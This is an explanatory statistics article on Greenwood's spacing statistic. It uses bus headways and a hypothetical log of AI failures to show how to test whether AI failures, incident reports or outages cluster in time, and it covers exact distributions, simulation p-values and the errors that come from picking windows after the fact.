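# Greenwood's spacing statistic as a test for clustering of AI failures in time

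## Why the timing of failures might reveal a shared cause

Greenwood's statistic measures how unevenly events fall over a period of time. It is the sum of the squares of the gaps between events, with each gap measured as a fraction of the whole period. Statisticians use it to test whether events bunch together more than independent events at a steady rate would. Major Greenwood, a British epidemiologist, introduced it in 1946 for the study of infectious disease, but the same test can be run on any list of dates, including the dates when a company's artificial intelligence (AI) system failed.

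Suppose such a company's model has failed twelve times in twelve weeks, and four of the failures came in the same week. The company has to decide whether to look for one fault behind the four or treat them as unrelated. Looking for a shared fault that does not exist wastes engineers' time, but treating the failures as unrelated may leave a real fault unfixed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a messier version of this choice in the spring of 2026, when users complained that its programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that Anthropic began investigating in early March. The complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and the company's own tests did not initially reproduce the problem. It eventually found three separate changes. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code put less reasoning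 effort into its answers by default. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn instead of just once. That bug alone took more than a week to find and confirm. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to be brief lowered the quality of the code.

Timing might help because each of these faults was present for a limited period. A fault can cause failures only while it is in place, so a fault that lasts two weeks in a year-long record concentrates its failures in those two weeks. Unrelated failures have no shared fault to group them in this way. A test of timing also needs only a list of when the failures happened, whereas a diagnosis needs code, logs and people who can read them. However, unrelated failures also occur close together by chance, and they do so more often than most people expect.

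### What unrelated failures look like

An event is one dated entry in a record, whether a failure, a report or a discovery. A gap is the time between one event and the next, between the start of the observation window and the first event, or between the last event and the end of the window. *A goodness-of-fit test based on a recursive product of spacings* (2021) notes that some fields call gaps spacings or waiting times. If n events fall strictly inside a fixed window, they make k = n + 1 gaps, so twelve events make thirteen gaps. The rate is the expected number of events per unit of time.

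The standard model of unrelated events is the constant-rate Poisson process. In this model, events occur one at a time and at a constant rate, and what happens in one stretch of time is independent of what happens in any separate stretch. If the rate is λ, the probability that a stretch of length t contains no events is e^(−λt), and the probability that it contains exactly one is λt · e^(−λt).

An important property follows. Take a window of length T in which exactly one event occurred, and ask how likely it is that the event fell within the first s units of time. That requires one event in the first stretch and none in the rest, so the probability is

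[λs · e^(−λs) × e^(−λ(T−s))] ÷ [λT · e^(−λT)] = s/T.

The rate λ has cancelled, so the event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window. The same holds for any number of events. Once their number is known, each is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window, independently of the others. *Generalized Spacing-Statistics and a New Family of Non-Parametric Tests* (Erdmann-Pham, Terhorst and Song, 2020) explains that, in terms of gaps, every way of dividing the window into k parts is equally likely. Our company therefore doesn't need to know the true rate at which its model fails, which it doesn't. It only needs to assume that the rate is constant, though this is a much bigger assumption than it sounds.

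Failures that occur at random are not evenly spaced. If they average one a week, the chance that the next failure follows within a day is between 13 and 14 percent, and so is the chance that it takes more than two weeks. Twelve failures spread at random over twelve weeks will fall exactly one to a week about once in 18,600 cases. On average, about four of the twelve weeks have no failures, so all twelve failures fall in the other eight. The chance that at least one calendar week contains three or more failures is 69 percent. For four or more it is 16 percent, and for five or more about 2 percent.

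So chance alone would produce a week as bad as the company's, with its four failures, in about one quarter out of six. Statisticians call this Poisson clumping, and it explains many apparent runs of shark attacks and other misfortunes. The bad week is therefore only weak evidence that the four failures were related, though they may still have been.

The chance of four or more failures in a week chosen in advance is only 1.4 percent, but using that figure here would make the evidence for a shared cause look much stronger than it is. The week drew attention because it was bad, and any of the twelve could have been the bad one. Calendar weeks are also arbitrary, since a run of failures from Thursday to Tuesday would be split between two of them and might go unnoticed. A fair test has to use the whole record, including the quiet stretches, and should not depend on where one period ends and the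 next begins. A measure that uses all the gaps between failures at once meets both requirements.

### Greenwood's problem

By 1946 Greenwood had spent decades studying events that come in bunches. He had worked with the statistician Udny Yule on why some people have repeated accidents or attacks of a disease, and with William Topley on how epidemics move through herds of mice. He had just retired, or was about to, from the chair of epidemiology at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, which he had held since the late 1920s, when he gave the Royal Statistical Society an address on "The Statistical Study of Infectious Diseases". The Journal of the Royal Statistical Society printed the address and the discussion in March 1946.

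Greenwood wanted to know whether the times at which patients became infected were random. They might not be, because one patient can infect the next. As Erdmann-Pham and colleagues reconstruct the problem, his hypothesis was that the infections came from a constant-rate Poisson process, and he proposed to test it with the statistic now named after him. The statistic is small when the gaps between events are nearly equal, and large when the events cluster and leave a few long gaps that take up most of the window.

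To interpret a large value of the statistic, we need to know how often chance would produce one at least as large. Greenwood could answer that question completely for two gaps. In that case a single event divides the window, and under the hypothesis of random timing it is equally likely to fall at any point. The gaps are very unequal only if the event falls near one of the edges. For example, the most unequal 5 percent of cases are those in which it falls in the first or last 2.5 percent of the window.

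Greenwood's complete solution for two gaps has little practical use, because two gaps means one event, and one event cannot cluster. For three or more gaps, he could not fully describe what chance would produce. Gardner solved the case of three gaps in 1952, and Moran worked out the average, the spread and two further summary quantities for any number of gaps in papers between 1947 and 1953. Tables of significance levels for up to twenty gaps appeared only around 1980. The difficulty was purely one of calculation, and computers have since removed it.

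### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Greenwood's statistic tests whether the company's twelve failures cluster, meaning that the gaps between them are more uneven than a constant-rate Poisson process usually gives. It takes a further argument to show that the failures have a common cause, meaning that one fault or condition produced several of them. Failures can cluster without a common cause, and they can have a common cause without clustering.

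Failures can cluster without a common cause. If twice as many people use a model in the week after its launch, it will probably fail about twice as often that week, even if each failure has a separate cause. One failure can also lead to others, as when a published report prompts people to look for similar failures. Several faults can also happen to overlap, which is roughly what happened at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. The changes reached different parts of its traffic on different schedules, and two of them were in force together for nearly two weeks. The company writes that the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". A test that found the complaints clustered would have been correct, but no single fault caused them.

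A single log entry can also cover several issues. In September 2025, Anthropic opened one ticket on its public status page for a decline in the quality of Claude's answers. The updates in *Model output quality* (2025) soon refer to a "second issue", and the closing note links to a technical account of three, but a count of tickets would include only one event.

Failures can also share a cause without clustering. For example, a record of complaints about Claude Code might run from 5 March to 25 March, a period when the lower reasoning effort was in force throughout. Users who ran into it might each have complained at a time of their own choosing, so the complaints could be scattered as they would be under a constant-rate Poisson process. Many of them would then have the same cause, but the gaps between them would not show it. Timing can reveal a cause that comes and goes within the window,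 but it is much worse at revealing one that is present the whole time.

Coincidences across companies raise the same problem on a larger scale. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, chatbots from four competing firms, all suffered outages on 3 September 2026. Something they all depend on may have broken. Users who lost one chatbot may also have crowded onto the next and overloaded it, which would cause outages on the same day without any shared component. We can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

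### Records to which the test might apply

Three kinds of dated record exist for deployed AI systems. Failure logs list the times at which a service broke down or degraded. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) presents a log of 5,868 outages at 30 providers, with duplicate reports merged. Incident reports are public accounts of harm or malfunction, many of them from the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025 in the AI Incident Database, one of the largest collections. Jailbreak discoveries are occasions when somebody finds a way to make a model ignore its restrictions. Finders can submit them to programmes such as 0DIN, a Mozilla platform that pays for reports of flaws and that *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes as specific to AI systems.

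The recorded date means something different in each type of record. In a failure log, it is normally close to when the system failed. In an incident database, it is typically the date of the report, which Abraham and colleagues say can lag the event by days to months. The number of reports also rises and falls with media attention and the scale of deployment. The date of a jailbreak discovery depends on when people were looking, because the weakness may have existed since the model's release. A cluster of dates might therefore reflect failures that happened close together, increased media coverage or a more intensive search for weaknesses.

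A search of preprints and the wider web found no published study that applies Greenwood's statistic to AI failures, incident reports or jailbreaks, so using it this way is still a proposal. The statistic is regularly used in other fields. Biologists used it in 2007 to show that the position of genes along a plant's chromosomes is related to their function, and *Modified Greenwood statistic and its application for statistical testing* (2024) develops it as a way to recognise data in which extreme values are common.

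The closest work the search found is *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025), a study of outages and recoveries at eight language-model services from three providers. Chu and colleagues also compared how well each provider contains its failures, and concluded that OpenAI's services were better isolated from one another than Anthropic's. That comparison bears on shared causes too, but it concerns which services fail together, while Greenwood's statistic concerns how failures are spaced in time. The study's data and code are public, so anyone who wants to try Greenwood's test on real outages could start with them.

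## How the statistic is calculated, with buses as the example

Let G stand for Greenwood's statistic. To calculate it from a list of dated events:

1. Sort the events from earliest to latest.
2. Take the gap between each event and the next. If the window has fixed edges, also take the gap before the first event and the gap after the last.
3. Divide each gap by the length of the window, so that the results add up to 1.
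4. Square each result.
5. Add the squares.

Suppose a company watches a model for ten days, and the model fails two, three and seven days after the start. The four gaps last 2, 1, 4 and 3 days, or 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 of the window. The squares of these fractions are 0.04, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to G = 0.30. Measuring the gaps in hours would give the same G, because step 3 removes the units. The last three steps can also be combined into one. *Modified Greenwood statistic and its application for statistical testing* defines G as the sum of the squared gaps divided by the square of the gaps' total length, here 30/100.

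The gaps are squared because otherwise they would always add up to 1, however the failures were spaced. A gap twice as long as another adds four times as much to G, so a few long gaps raise it.

### The link to the coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation (CV) is a common measure of how much a set of numbers varies. It is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and its square, CV², is the variance divided by the square of the mean. G carries the same information as the CV² of the gaps. To see why, measure each of the k gaps as a fraction of the window. The k fractions add up to 1, so their mean is 1/k. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their mean:

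variance = G/k − 1/k².

Dividing by the square of the mean is the same as multiplying by k², which gives

CV² = kG − 1.

In the ten-day example, kG − 1 = 4 × 0.30 − 1 = 0.20. The gaps have a mean of 2.5 days and a variance of 1.25, and dividing the variance by the squared mean gives the same result, 1.25/6.25 = 0.20.

The variance here is the sum of the squared deviations divided by k. Many calculators and spreadsheets divide by k − 1 instead, as statisticians do when they estimate the variance of a larger population from a sample. Anyone using that version has to multiply its CV² by (k − 1)/k before using the formula.

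In the formula, CV² can't be negative, so G is at least 1/k. It equals 1/k only when all the gaps are equal. G is at most 1, because the fractions add up to 1 and the square of a fraction between 0 and 1 is no larger than the fraction itself. It reaches 1 only when a single gap fills the whole window.

G reaches its maximum of 1 only if every failure falls at the very start or the very end of the fixed window. If twelve failures all happen at the same moment halfway through the window, they leave two gaps of half the window each and eleven gaps of zero. G is then 0.5, although the failures could not be closer together.

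### Where the window begins and ends

Step 2 allows for two kinds of window, and the choice determines k.

A fixed window has edges that don't depend on the events, such as the first and last days of a quarter. As before, n events make k = n + 1 gaps. *The Distribution of the Square Sum of Dirichlet Random Variables* (Royen, 2010) defines Greenwood's statistic this way. The other kind of window runs from the first event to the last, so n events make only k = n − 1 gaps, or eleven for twelve failures.

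If the events come from a constant-rate Poisson process, either choice is valid. Given the times of the first and last events, the events between them are equally likely to fall anywhere in that stretch, just as all the events are in a fixed window. The same table of chance values therefore works for both, as long as the reader looks up the right k.

The choice of window can still change the answer completely. Suppose a model fails only on twelve successive days, once a day, in the middle of a twelve-week quarter. From the first failure to the last there are eleven gaps of one day each, so CV² is zero and the record looks perfectly regular. The fixed window adds a quiet stretch of 36.5 days at each end. G is then 0.379 and CV² is 3.93, so the gaps are far more uneven than random failures would normally produce. The fixed window gives the more useful answer here because the model was running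 throughout the quiet stretches, so the absence of failures is real evidence.

However, that evidence is only good if nobody chose the window's edges by looking at the failures. If a company starts its log because of a failure, it has no real first gap to measure. If it runs the test right after a bad week and ends the window there, it cuts off any quiet stretch that might have followed. When the edges are unknown or suspect, it is safer to measure from the first event to the last, even though this loses two gaps.

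Software follows both conventions. PySATL's *Greenwood test for uniformity*, written in Python, takes the event times and adds the edges of the window before calculating the gaps. Renext's *CV2 test of exponentiality*, written in R, takes a plain list of values, which here would be the gaps themselves. Sources also differ on whether n is the number of events or the number of gaps. Royen warns that n in his table counts the squares, not the observations.

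### Eleven buses in an hour

The usual illustration of Greenwood's statistic uses eleven buses reaching a stop in an hour. It compares an even timetable with an uneven one, then shows where random arrivals would fall relative to the two. The idea is good, but two of the numbers are wrong.

In the first timetable, eleven buses come six minutes apart. The window runs from the first bus to the last, so it has ten gaps and lasts an hour. Each gap is a tenth of the hour, so G = 10 × 0.1² = 0.100, the minimum for ten gaps.

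In the second timetable, six buses come ten minutes apart and then five more come at two-minute intervals in the last ten minutes. G is 0.144, not roughly 0.17 as the illustration gives it, because six buses ten minutes apart have only five gaps between them. Those gaps take up the first fifty minutes, and the other five buses add five gaps of two minutes each. In minutes, the squared gaps add up to 5 × 100 + 5 × 4 = 520, and dividing by 60² = 3,600 gives 0.144.

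The figure of 0.17 seems to come from counting buses instead of gaps. The squares of six ten-minute gaps and five two-minute gaps add up to 620, and 620/3,600 is 0.172. But those gaps would total seventy minutes, and the six long ones alone would fill the hour.

The second, more important mistake is the illustration's claim that random arrivals would give a value between 0.10, for the perfectly even timetable, and 0.17, for the one that looks bunched. The average value of G for random arrivals is 2/(k + 1), which for ten gaps is 2/11, or 0.182. The median in Royen's table is 0.172, so about half of all random timetables give values above the claimed range.

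The supposedly bunched timetable is therefore more regular than most random ones, since only about one in six of those would have a lower G. A test for clustering would show no sign of it, and a test for unusual regularity would not be statistically significant.

G is much higher when the buses really are bunched. Suppose eight of the ten gaps last one minute and the other two last 26 minutes. The squares add up to 8 + 2 × 676 = 1,360, so G = 0.378 and CV² = 2.78. In Royen's table, the 99.5th percentile of CV² for ten gaps is 2.64, so fewer than one random timetable in 200 would be this uneven.

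| Ten gaps in one hour | G | CV² |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of 6 minutes | 0.100 | 0 |
| Five of 10 minutes, five of 2 minutes | 0.144 | 0.44 |
| Random arrivals, on average | 0.182 | 0.82 |
| Two of 26 minutes, eight of 1 minute | 0.378 | 2.78 |

Almost all of that last value comes from the two long gaps, which contribute 1,352 of the 1,360. Bunched buses raise G mainly because they leave long gaps elsewhere in the hour. G doesn't depend on the order of the gaps, so it would be the same whether the eight short gaps came in one run or several.

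A value of G therefore means nothing until we compare it with the values that random events would produce, and the comparison has to use the same number of gaps. The National Academies' *Transit Capacity and Quality of Service Manual*, an American handbook for transport planners, happens to contain a good example. Its buses are due every ten minutes but arrive at intervals of 12, 8, 14, 6, 7 and 13 minutes. For these six gaps G is 0.183, almost exactly the average for random arrivals with ten gaps. But with six gaps the random average is 2/7, or 0.286, and the smallest possible value is 0.167. So these buses are close to evenly spaced. (The manual gives the standard deviation as 3.4 minutes, which is the k − 1 version. Dividing by k gives 3.1.)

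Random events usually give a value of G well below the midpoint between its smallest and largest possible values. For ten gaps, the midpoint between 0.1 and 1 is 0.55, which is well above the value for even the badly bunched timetable. In the plant study mentioned earlier, *Locational distribution of gene functional classes in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Riley, Clare and King (2007) write that values "roughly half way between" low and high indicate randomness, but their analysis did not rely on this rule. For each group of genes, they ran 1,000 simulations that placed the same number of genes at random, then ranked the real value of G among the simulated ones. They found unusual evenness as well as clustering. On one strand of chromosome IV, the genes for binding calcium were more evenly spaced than in any of the 1,000 simulations.

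### How transport planners measure bunching

Planners call the gap between one vehicle and the next the headway. They have studied uneven headways for decades without settling on a single measure. *Headway variability in public transport* (Tirachini, Godachevich and colleagues, 2021) reviews measures ranging from the coefficient of variation to counts of buses that run too close together. In Chicago, for example, two buses count as bunched if they are 60 seconds apart or less. That rule would count all eight short gaps in the bunched timetable, although they add almost nothing to G.

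The coefficient of variation of the headways is G in another form. If the headways fill the window and the variance is calculated with divisor k, the coefficient equals √(kG − 1). The National Academies recommend this coefficient as the best available measure of bunching on frequent routes.

G also has a direct meaning for passengers. Suppose a passenger turns up at a random moment and boards the next bus. The chance of arriving during a particular gap is that gap's share of the window, and the average wait is then half the gap. Averaging over all the gaps gives

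average wait = ½ × length of window × G.

The average wait is 3 minutes for the hour with even gaps, 4 minutes 20 seconds for the supposedly bunched timetable, and 11 minutes 20 seconds for the one that really is bunched. All three have the same number of buses. Tirachini and colleagues give the same result in the form planners use, which is half the mean headway multiplied by (1 + CV²).

*Estimating Bus Passenger Waiting Times from Incomplete Bus Arrivals Data* splits this wait into two parts. The first depends on the number of buses, and passengers would face it even with perfect spacing. The second comes from uneven spacing, and planners call it excess waiting time. It is in effect Greenwood's statistic with its minimum, 1/k, subtracted and the result converted to minutes. It equals half the window multiplied by (G − 1/k), or 8 minutes 20 seconds in the bunched timetable. London and Singapore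 use excess waiting time in the incentives they offer bus operators, and the British government asks local authorities about it in its *Punctuality survey questionnaire* for services with six or more buses an hour.

Transit planners use the CV to measure how far buses have strayed from even spacing, for which the CV is zero. The National Academies label a CV from 0.53 to 0.74 "Frequent bunching" and anything from 0.75 upwards "Most vehicles bunched". Greenwood's test instead compares the spacing of events with random spacing, for which the CV is close to 1 when there are many gaps. The uneven timetable in the usual illustration has a CV of 0.67, so a planner would be right to call it bunched, even though its buses are more evenly spaced than random ones.

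Real buses show the same contrast. Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *A Bunch of Gaps*, measured headways on Chicago's most frequent routes during weekday rush hours in February 2024. They analyzed 92 combinations of route, direction and time of day separately. CV ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, with a median of 0.59. They note that at a CV of 0.5, passengers wait as long as they would for a reliable service with headways 25 percent longer. Even the least regular of the 92 cases was more regular than a constant-rate Poisson process. Each figure pools headways from every stop and many days, so particular stops on particular days may well have been less regular.

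Buses can interact strongly and still pass a test for clustering. As Tirachini and colleagues explain, a late bus has more passengers to load, takes longer at stops and falls further behind. The bus behind it has fewer passengers to pick up and catches up. One delay makes the next more likely, even though the two buses share no fault. But buses usually leave the terminal on a fixed schedule, and *Computing Headway Bounds under Worst-Case Bunching in Fixed-Line Transit Systems* (2026) describes how operators hold some of them at stops to even out the gaps. The interaction raises G above its minimum, while the schedule and the holding keep it below the average for random arrivals. An unremarkable value of G therefore doesn't prove that events are independent, because one influence may be bunching them while another spreads them out.

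## What independent events produce

Suppose the company's twelve failures came 3, 5, 19, 36, 37, 39, 41, 44, 58, 64, 74 and 80 days after the start of its 84-day window. The bad week is the sixth, with four failures between day 36 and day 41. The thirteen gaps last 3, 2, 14, 17, 1, 2, 2, 3, 14, 6, 10, 6 and 4 days. Their squares add up to 900, so G = 900/84² = 0.128, and CV² is 0.66.

Whether 0.128 is high depends on which values of G are usual when failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. In that case, every way of dividing the window into thirteen parts is equally likely, so we can work out how often each value of G occurs.

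### The average and the spread

The first gap takes up more than a fraction x of the window only if all k − 1 events fall in the rest of it. Each event does so with probability 1 − x, so

P(first gap > x) = (1 − x)^(k−1).

LibreTexts' *Conditional Arrival Densities and Order Statistics* shows that the same formula holds for every other gap, including the one from the last event to the end of the window. With thirteen gaps, the chance that a particular one lasts more than two weeks is (5/6)^12, or 11 percent.

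We could get the mean of G from this formula, but Steutel (1963), in *Random division of an interval*, gives a shorter route that also yields the variance. Take k independent waiting times from a constant-rate Poisson process whose average wait is 1, and call their total S. If we divide each waiting time by S, we get k fractions that add up to 1, and they behave exactly like the gaps in a random record. The sum of the squared waiting times is therefore S² × G. S and G are also independent, so the averages multiply:

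average sum of squared waiting times = (average of S²) × (average of G).

The square of one waiting time averages 2, so the left side is 2k. The average of S² is k(k + 1). Dividing gives

mean of G = 2/(k + 1).

For the variance, square both sides before averaging. The squared sum contains k fourth powers, which average 24 each, and k(k − 1) products of two different squares, which average 2 × 2 = 4 each. The total is 24k + 4k(k − 1) = 4k(k + 5). The average of S⁴ is k(k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3), so the average of G² is 4(k + 5)/[(k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)]. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves

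variance of G = 4(k − 1)/[(k + 1)²(k + 2)(k + 3)].

The formulas can be checked by hand for a single event, which splits the window into two gaps. If the event falls at a fraction u of the window, then G = u² + (1 − u)² = ½ + 2(u − ½)². The average of (u − ½)² is 1/12, so the mean is ½ + 1/6 = 2/3, matching the formula. The average of (u − ½)⁴ is 1/80, so the variance is 4 × (1/80 − 1/144) = 1/45, matching the formula's 4/(9 × 4 × 5).

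For thirteen gaps, the mean is 0.143 and the standard deviation is 0.032. The company's 0.128 is about half a standard deviation below the mean. Its failures are, if anything, a little more evenly spaced than random ones usually are, despite the bad week. Four of them came close together, but none of the gaps is very long.

### The long right tail

A formula that Steutel quotes for the ordered gaps implies that the longest of k random gaps takes up, on average, (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)/k of the window. For thirteen gaps this is 24 percent, or about 20 days out of 84. One gap of that length contributes 0.060 to G, whose average is 0.143. If chance makes the longest gap twice as long, its contribution quadruples. A long gap can therefore raise G well above its average, but G can't fall below 1/k, so its distribution has a short left side and a long right tail.

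Moran proved in 1947 that the distribution approaches a normal curve as the number of gaps grows, but noted that it does so extremely slowly. *Approximating the distribution of Greenwood's statistic* (Does, Helmers and Klaassen, 1988) tabulates the distribution's skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a normal curve. The skewness is 1.71 for 11 gaps, 1.22 for 51, 0.93 for 101 and still 0.31 for 1,001. For a large number of gaps k, it is close to 10/√k, so halving it takes four times as many events.

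The normal curve approximates Greenwood's statistic poorly for records of the size most companies would have. For ten gaps, the statistic has a mean of 0.182 and a standard deviation of 0.0437. A normal curve with those values puts the 99th percentile, which only 1 percent of random records should exceed, at 0.283, but the true value is 0.333. A company that used 0.283 as its threshold would get false alarms from about 3 percent of random records instead of the intended 1 percent.

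With ten gaps, the normal curve puts the 2.5th percentile of G at 0.096, but G is never below 0.100. A test that used 0.096 as its threshold could therefore never detect unusually even spacing.

The simpler large-sample formulas that some sources give add a further error. *Modified Greenwood statistic and its application for statistical testing* quotes a mean of 2/k and a variance of 4/k³. For ten gaps, these put the 95th percentile at 0.304, when the true value is 0.265. A company using them would miss real clustering more often than necessary. The same paper compares the normal curve with simulations of a closely related statistic for samples of 100 to 1,000, and concludes that the curve is of little use for setting thresholds even at those sizes.

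An Edgeworth expansion, which adjusts the normal curve for skewness and heavy tails, is much more accurate. Does and colleagues found that its largest error in any probability was about 0.03 for 11 to 31 gaps. The uncorrected normal curve was off by as much as 0.04 even with 251 gaps. But an error of 0.03 is still too large for a test at the 0.05 or 0.01 level, which needs the exact distribution or a simulation.

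### The exact distribution

With three gaps, the exact distribution of G can be found from a drawing. The three fractions add up to 1, so each possible record is a point in an equilateral triangle, and under independence every point is equally likely. The records with G below a value z lie inside a disc around the centre, where the gaps are equal. The probability that G is below z is the share of the triangle that the disc covers.

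While the disc fits inside the triangle, we only have to divide its area by the triangle's. The disc touches the sides when z = ½, and it then covers 60 percent of the triangle. A larger disc extends past the sides, so we also have to subtract the parts outside the triangle.

Each further gap adds a dimension, so the triangle becomes a tetrahedron and then its higher-dimensional equivalents, and the disc becomes a ball. The simple formula works only while the ball fits inside this shape, which is up to G = 1/(k − 1). For ten gaps, fewer than one random record in 200 has a G that low. Erdmann-Pham and colleagues show that the formula can change each time G passes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the full distribution for ten gaps has nine pieces.

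Gardner used this geometry in 1952 to solve the case of three gaps. Does and colleagues credit both him and Greenwood with one gap more than Erdmann-Pham and colleagues do, probably because of the confusion over whether n counts events or gaps. In 1953, Darling's *On a Class of Problems Related to the Random Division* gave an integral for statistics that add up some function of each gap. The integral covers G, but it is hard to turn into probabilities.

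Building up from small cases worked in practice. If the first gap takes up a fraction u, the others divide the remaining 1 − u at random, so the distribution for k gaps follows from the one for k − 1 by averaging over u. Steutel wrote this step as an integral in 1963 and remarked that the expressions soon become awkward. In 1979 Burrows used a computer to do the integrals and published exact thresholds for up to about ten gaps. Currie extended them to about twenty in 1981. In the same year Stephens published approximate thresholds for larger numbers of gaps by fitting standard curves to Moran's four summary quantities.

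Royen went up to 100 gaps in 2010, with a series that requires far more precision in the calculation than the eight digits he prints. These are some of his values for CV², where k is the number of gaps:

| k | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.724 | 1.645 | 2.330 |
| 20 | 0.834 | 1.590 | 2.142 |
| 50 | 0.921 | 1.439 | 1.783 |
| 100 | 0.956 | 1.327 | 1.553 |

For k gaps, G = (CV² + 1)/k, so the 99th percentile of G for ten gaps is (2.330 + 1)/10 = 0.333. CV² stays closer to 1 when there are more gaps, so a CV² of 1.5 is unremarkable for ten gaps but significant at the 5 percent level for fifty.

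The company has thirteen gaps. Royen's 95th percentiles are 1.641 for twelve gaps and 1.631 for fourteen, so the threshold for thirteen is about 1.64, which corresponds to G = 0.203. The company's value of 0.66, or G = 0.128, is well below that threshold.

If a table has no row for the right k, the threshold for a smaller k is a safe substitute, as long as the threshold is for G rather than CV². Erdmann-Pham and colleagues prove that random records with more gaps are always less likely to exceed a given G. With the row for twelve gaps, the company would need a G of 0.220 instead of 0.203, so it would raise fewer false alarms.

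The same authors removed the upper limit on k in 2020. They extended the calculation of the mean and variance to every higher power of G:

average of G^m = [(k − 1)! m! / (2m + k − 1)!] × the coefficient of x^m in (1 + 2x + 12x² + 120x³ + …)^k.

When m = 1, the coefficient is 2k, and the formula again gives 2/(k + 1). The algorithm then reconstructs the distribution from a long list of these averages, with an error inversely proportional to the length of the list. An ordinary laptop takes about five seconds to do this for a record of 10,000 points.

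### Finding a p-value by simulation

The p-value of a test for clustering is the probability that independent events at a constant rate would give a G at least as large as the one observed. Most users will find it easiest to simulate:

1. Calculate G for the real record, and count its events.
2. Draw the same number of random numbers between 0 and 1, and sort them.
3. Add 0 and 1 as the edges of the window, take the gaps, and add up their squares.
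4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say m = 9,999.
5. Count how many of the simulated values are at least as large as the real one, and call this number b.
6. The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If the window runs from the first event to the last, those two events are its edges, so step 2 needs two fewer random numbers. The p-value for the company's record is about 0.64, meaning that nearly two thirds of random records are at least as uneven.

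Using b/m, the share of simulations that reached the real value, in the last step would reject independence too often. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the failures are random, the real G is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 real and simulated values. It is therefore the largest once in m + 1 times, and b/m would then give a probability of zero. With only 20 simulations, a company that rejects independence whenever b/m is 0.05 or less does so for 9.5 percent of random records. With 1,000 simulations the figure is 5.1 percent, and the excess hardly matters for a single test.

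A p-value of zero matters more when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 simulations for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for the number of tests can remove them.

More simulations don't always make a test better at detecting real effects (*More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*, 2026). With 19 simulations, the p-value is 0.05 if none of them reaches the real G. With 30, the test can still reject independence at the 5 percent level only if none reaches it, because a single one makes the p-value 2/31, or 0.065. At least one is more likely to reach it among 30 simulations than among 19, so the test rejects independence less often with 30. The problem disappears if 5 percent of m + 1 is a whole number. It would be negligible anyway with 9,999 simulations, which give a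 random error of about 0.2 percentage points for a p-value near 0.05.

Simulation can also reproduce how a particular log was recorded, which a table of critical values can't. For example, if a log records only the day of each failure, two failures on the same day have a gap of zero. Rounding the simulated times to whole days applies the same loss of detail to the simulated gaps.

### One tail or two

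A test for clustering uses only the upper tail, because clustering makes G large. A company might also want to know about failures that are too evenly spaced. For example, a program that gradually uses up a server's memory may crash it every few days, at nearly regular intervals. Those failures have a common cause, but their G is low.

A two-tailed test can detect both clustering and unusually even spacing. At the 5 percent level, it rejects independence if G is below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th. For twenty gaps, Royen's values for these thresholds, expressed as CV², are 0.405 and 1.821. The one-tailed threshold for clustering is 1.590, so a CV² of 1.7 is significant in a one-tailed test but not in a two-tailed one. The test therefore has to be chosen before anyone calculates G. If a company calculates G first and then picks the tail that contains its result, it has in effect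 run a two-tailed test at the 10 percent level.

Because the distribution has a long right tail, the upper and lower thresholds are not equally far from the mean. For ten gaps, the upper threshold is twice as far from the mean as the lower one. It is therefore best to calculate a two-tailed p-value from a simulation by doubling the smaller of the two one-tailed p-values and capping the result at 1.

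### Windows chosen after the fact

Suppose somebody at the company notices the bad week and tests only the three weeks that end with it, from day 21 to day 42, instead of the whole quarter. The gaps last 15, 1, 2, 2 and 1 days, so G is 235/441, or 0.533. The random average for five gaps is 0.333. The p-value is about 0.04, so the company would conclude that its failures cluster.

Suppose a colleague tests only the bad week, from day 35 to day 42. The gaps last 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 days, so G is 0.224, close to the minimum of 0.200. Only about 3 percent of random records with four events have gaps this even, so the colleague would conclude that the failures are suspiciously regular.

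Both use the same four failures and do the arithmetic correctly. The p-value of 0.04 would be right if the company had chosen its three-week window in advance. But the quarter contains ten runs of three consecutive calendar weeks, and the company tested the one that caught its attention. A quiet stretch next to a bad week is easy to find even in a random record.

The simplest protection is to fix the window before the failures happen, for example by always testing calendar quarters. If a cluster has already attracted attention, the company can treat it as a hypothesis and test the next quarter's failures instead, though this won't help if the fault has gone by then.

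The company can also simulate the search. For each simulated quarter, it would calculate the p-value of every three-week run and keep the smallest. The fraction of simulated quarters in which the smallest is 0.04 or less is a valid p-value if the simulation includes everything the company would have been willing to try.

Another approach is to measure directly how surprising the bad week is. A scan statistic is the largest number of events in any stretch of a given length, wherever the stretch begins. *Approximating the Distribution of the Scan Statistic Using Moments* uses clumps, which are sets of consecutive points within a given distance. Twelve failures at random times over twelve weeks produce, on average, 0.65 sets of four consecutive failures within seven days, so finding one such set is roughly what a company should expect.

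### Testing every month

Repeated testing causes the same problem even if every window is fixed in advance. Suppose a company tests each month's failures separately at the 5 percent level. If its failures are independent and their rate is constant, each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 percent. If the company tests five services separately each month, it runs 60 tests a year. It should then expect three false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 95 percent.

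Some companies might prefer to test the whole record to date each month. Those tests use overlapping data, so they are not independent and the 46 percent no longer applies. But the chance of a false alarm during the year is still higher than 5 percent, because each monthly test can produce one.

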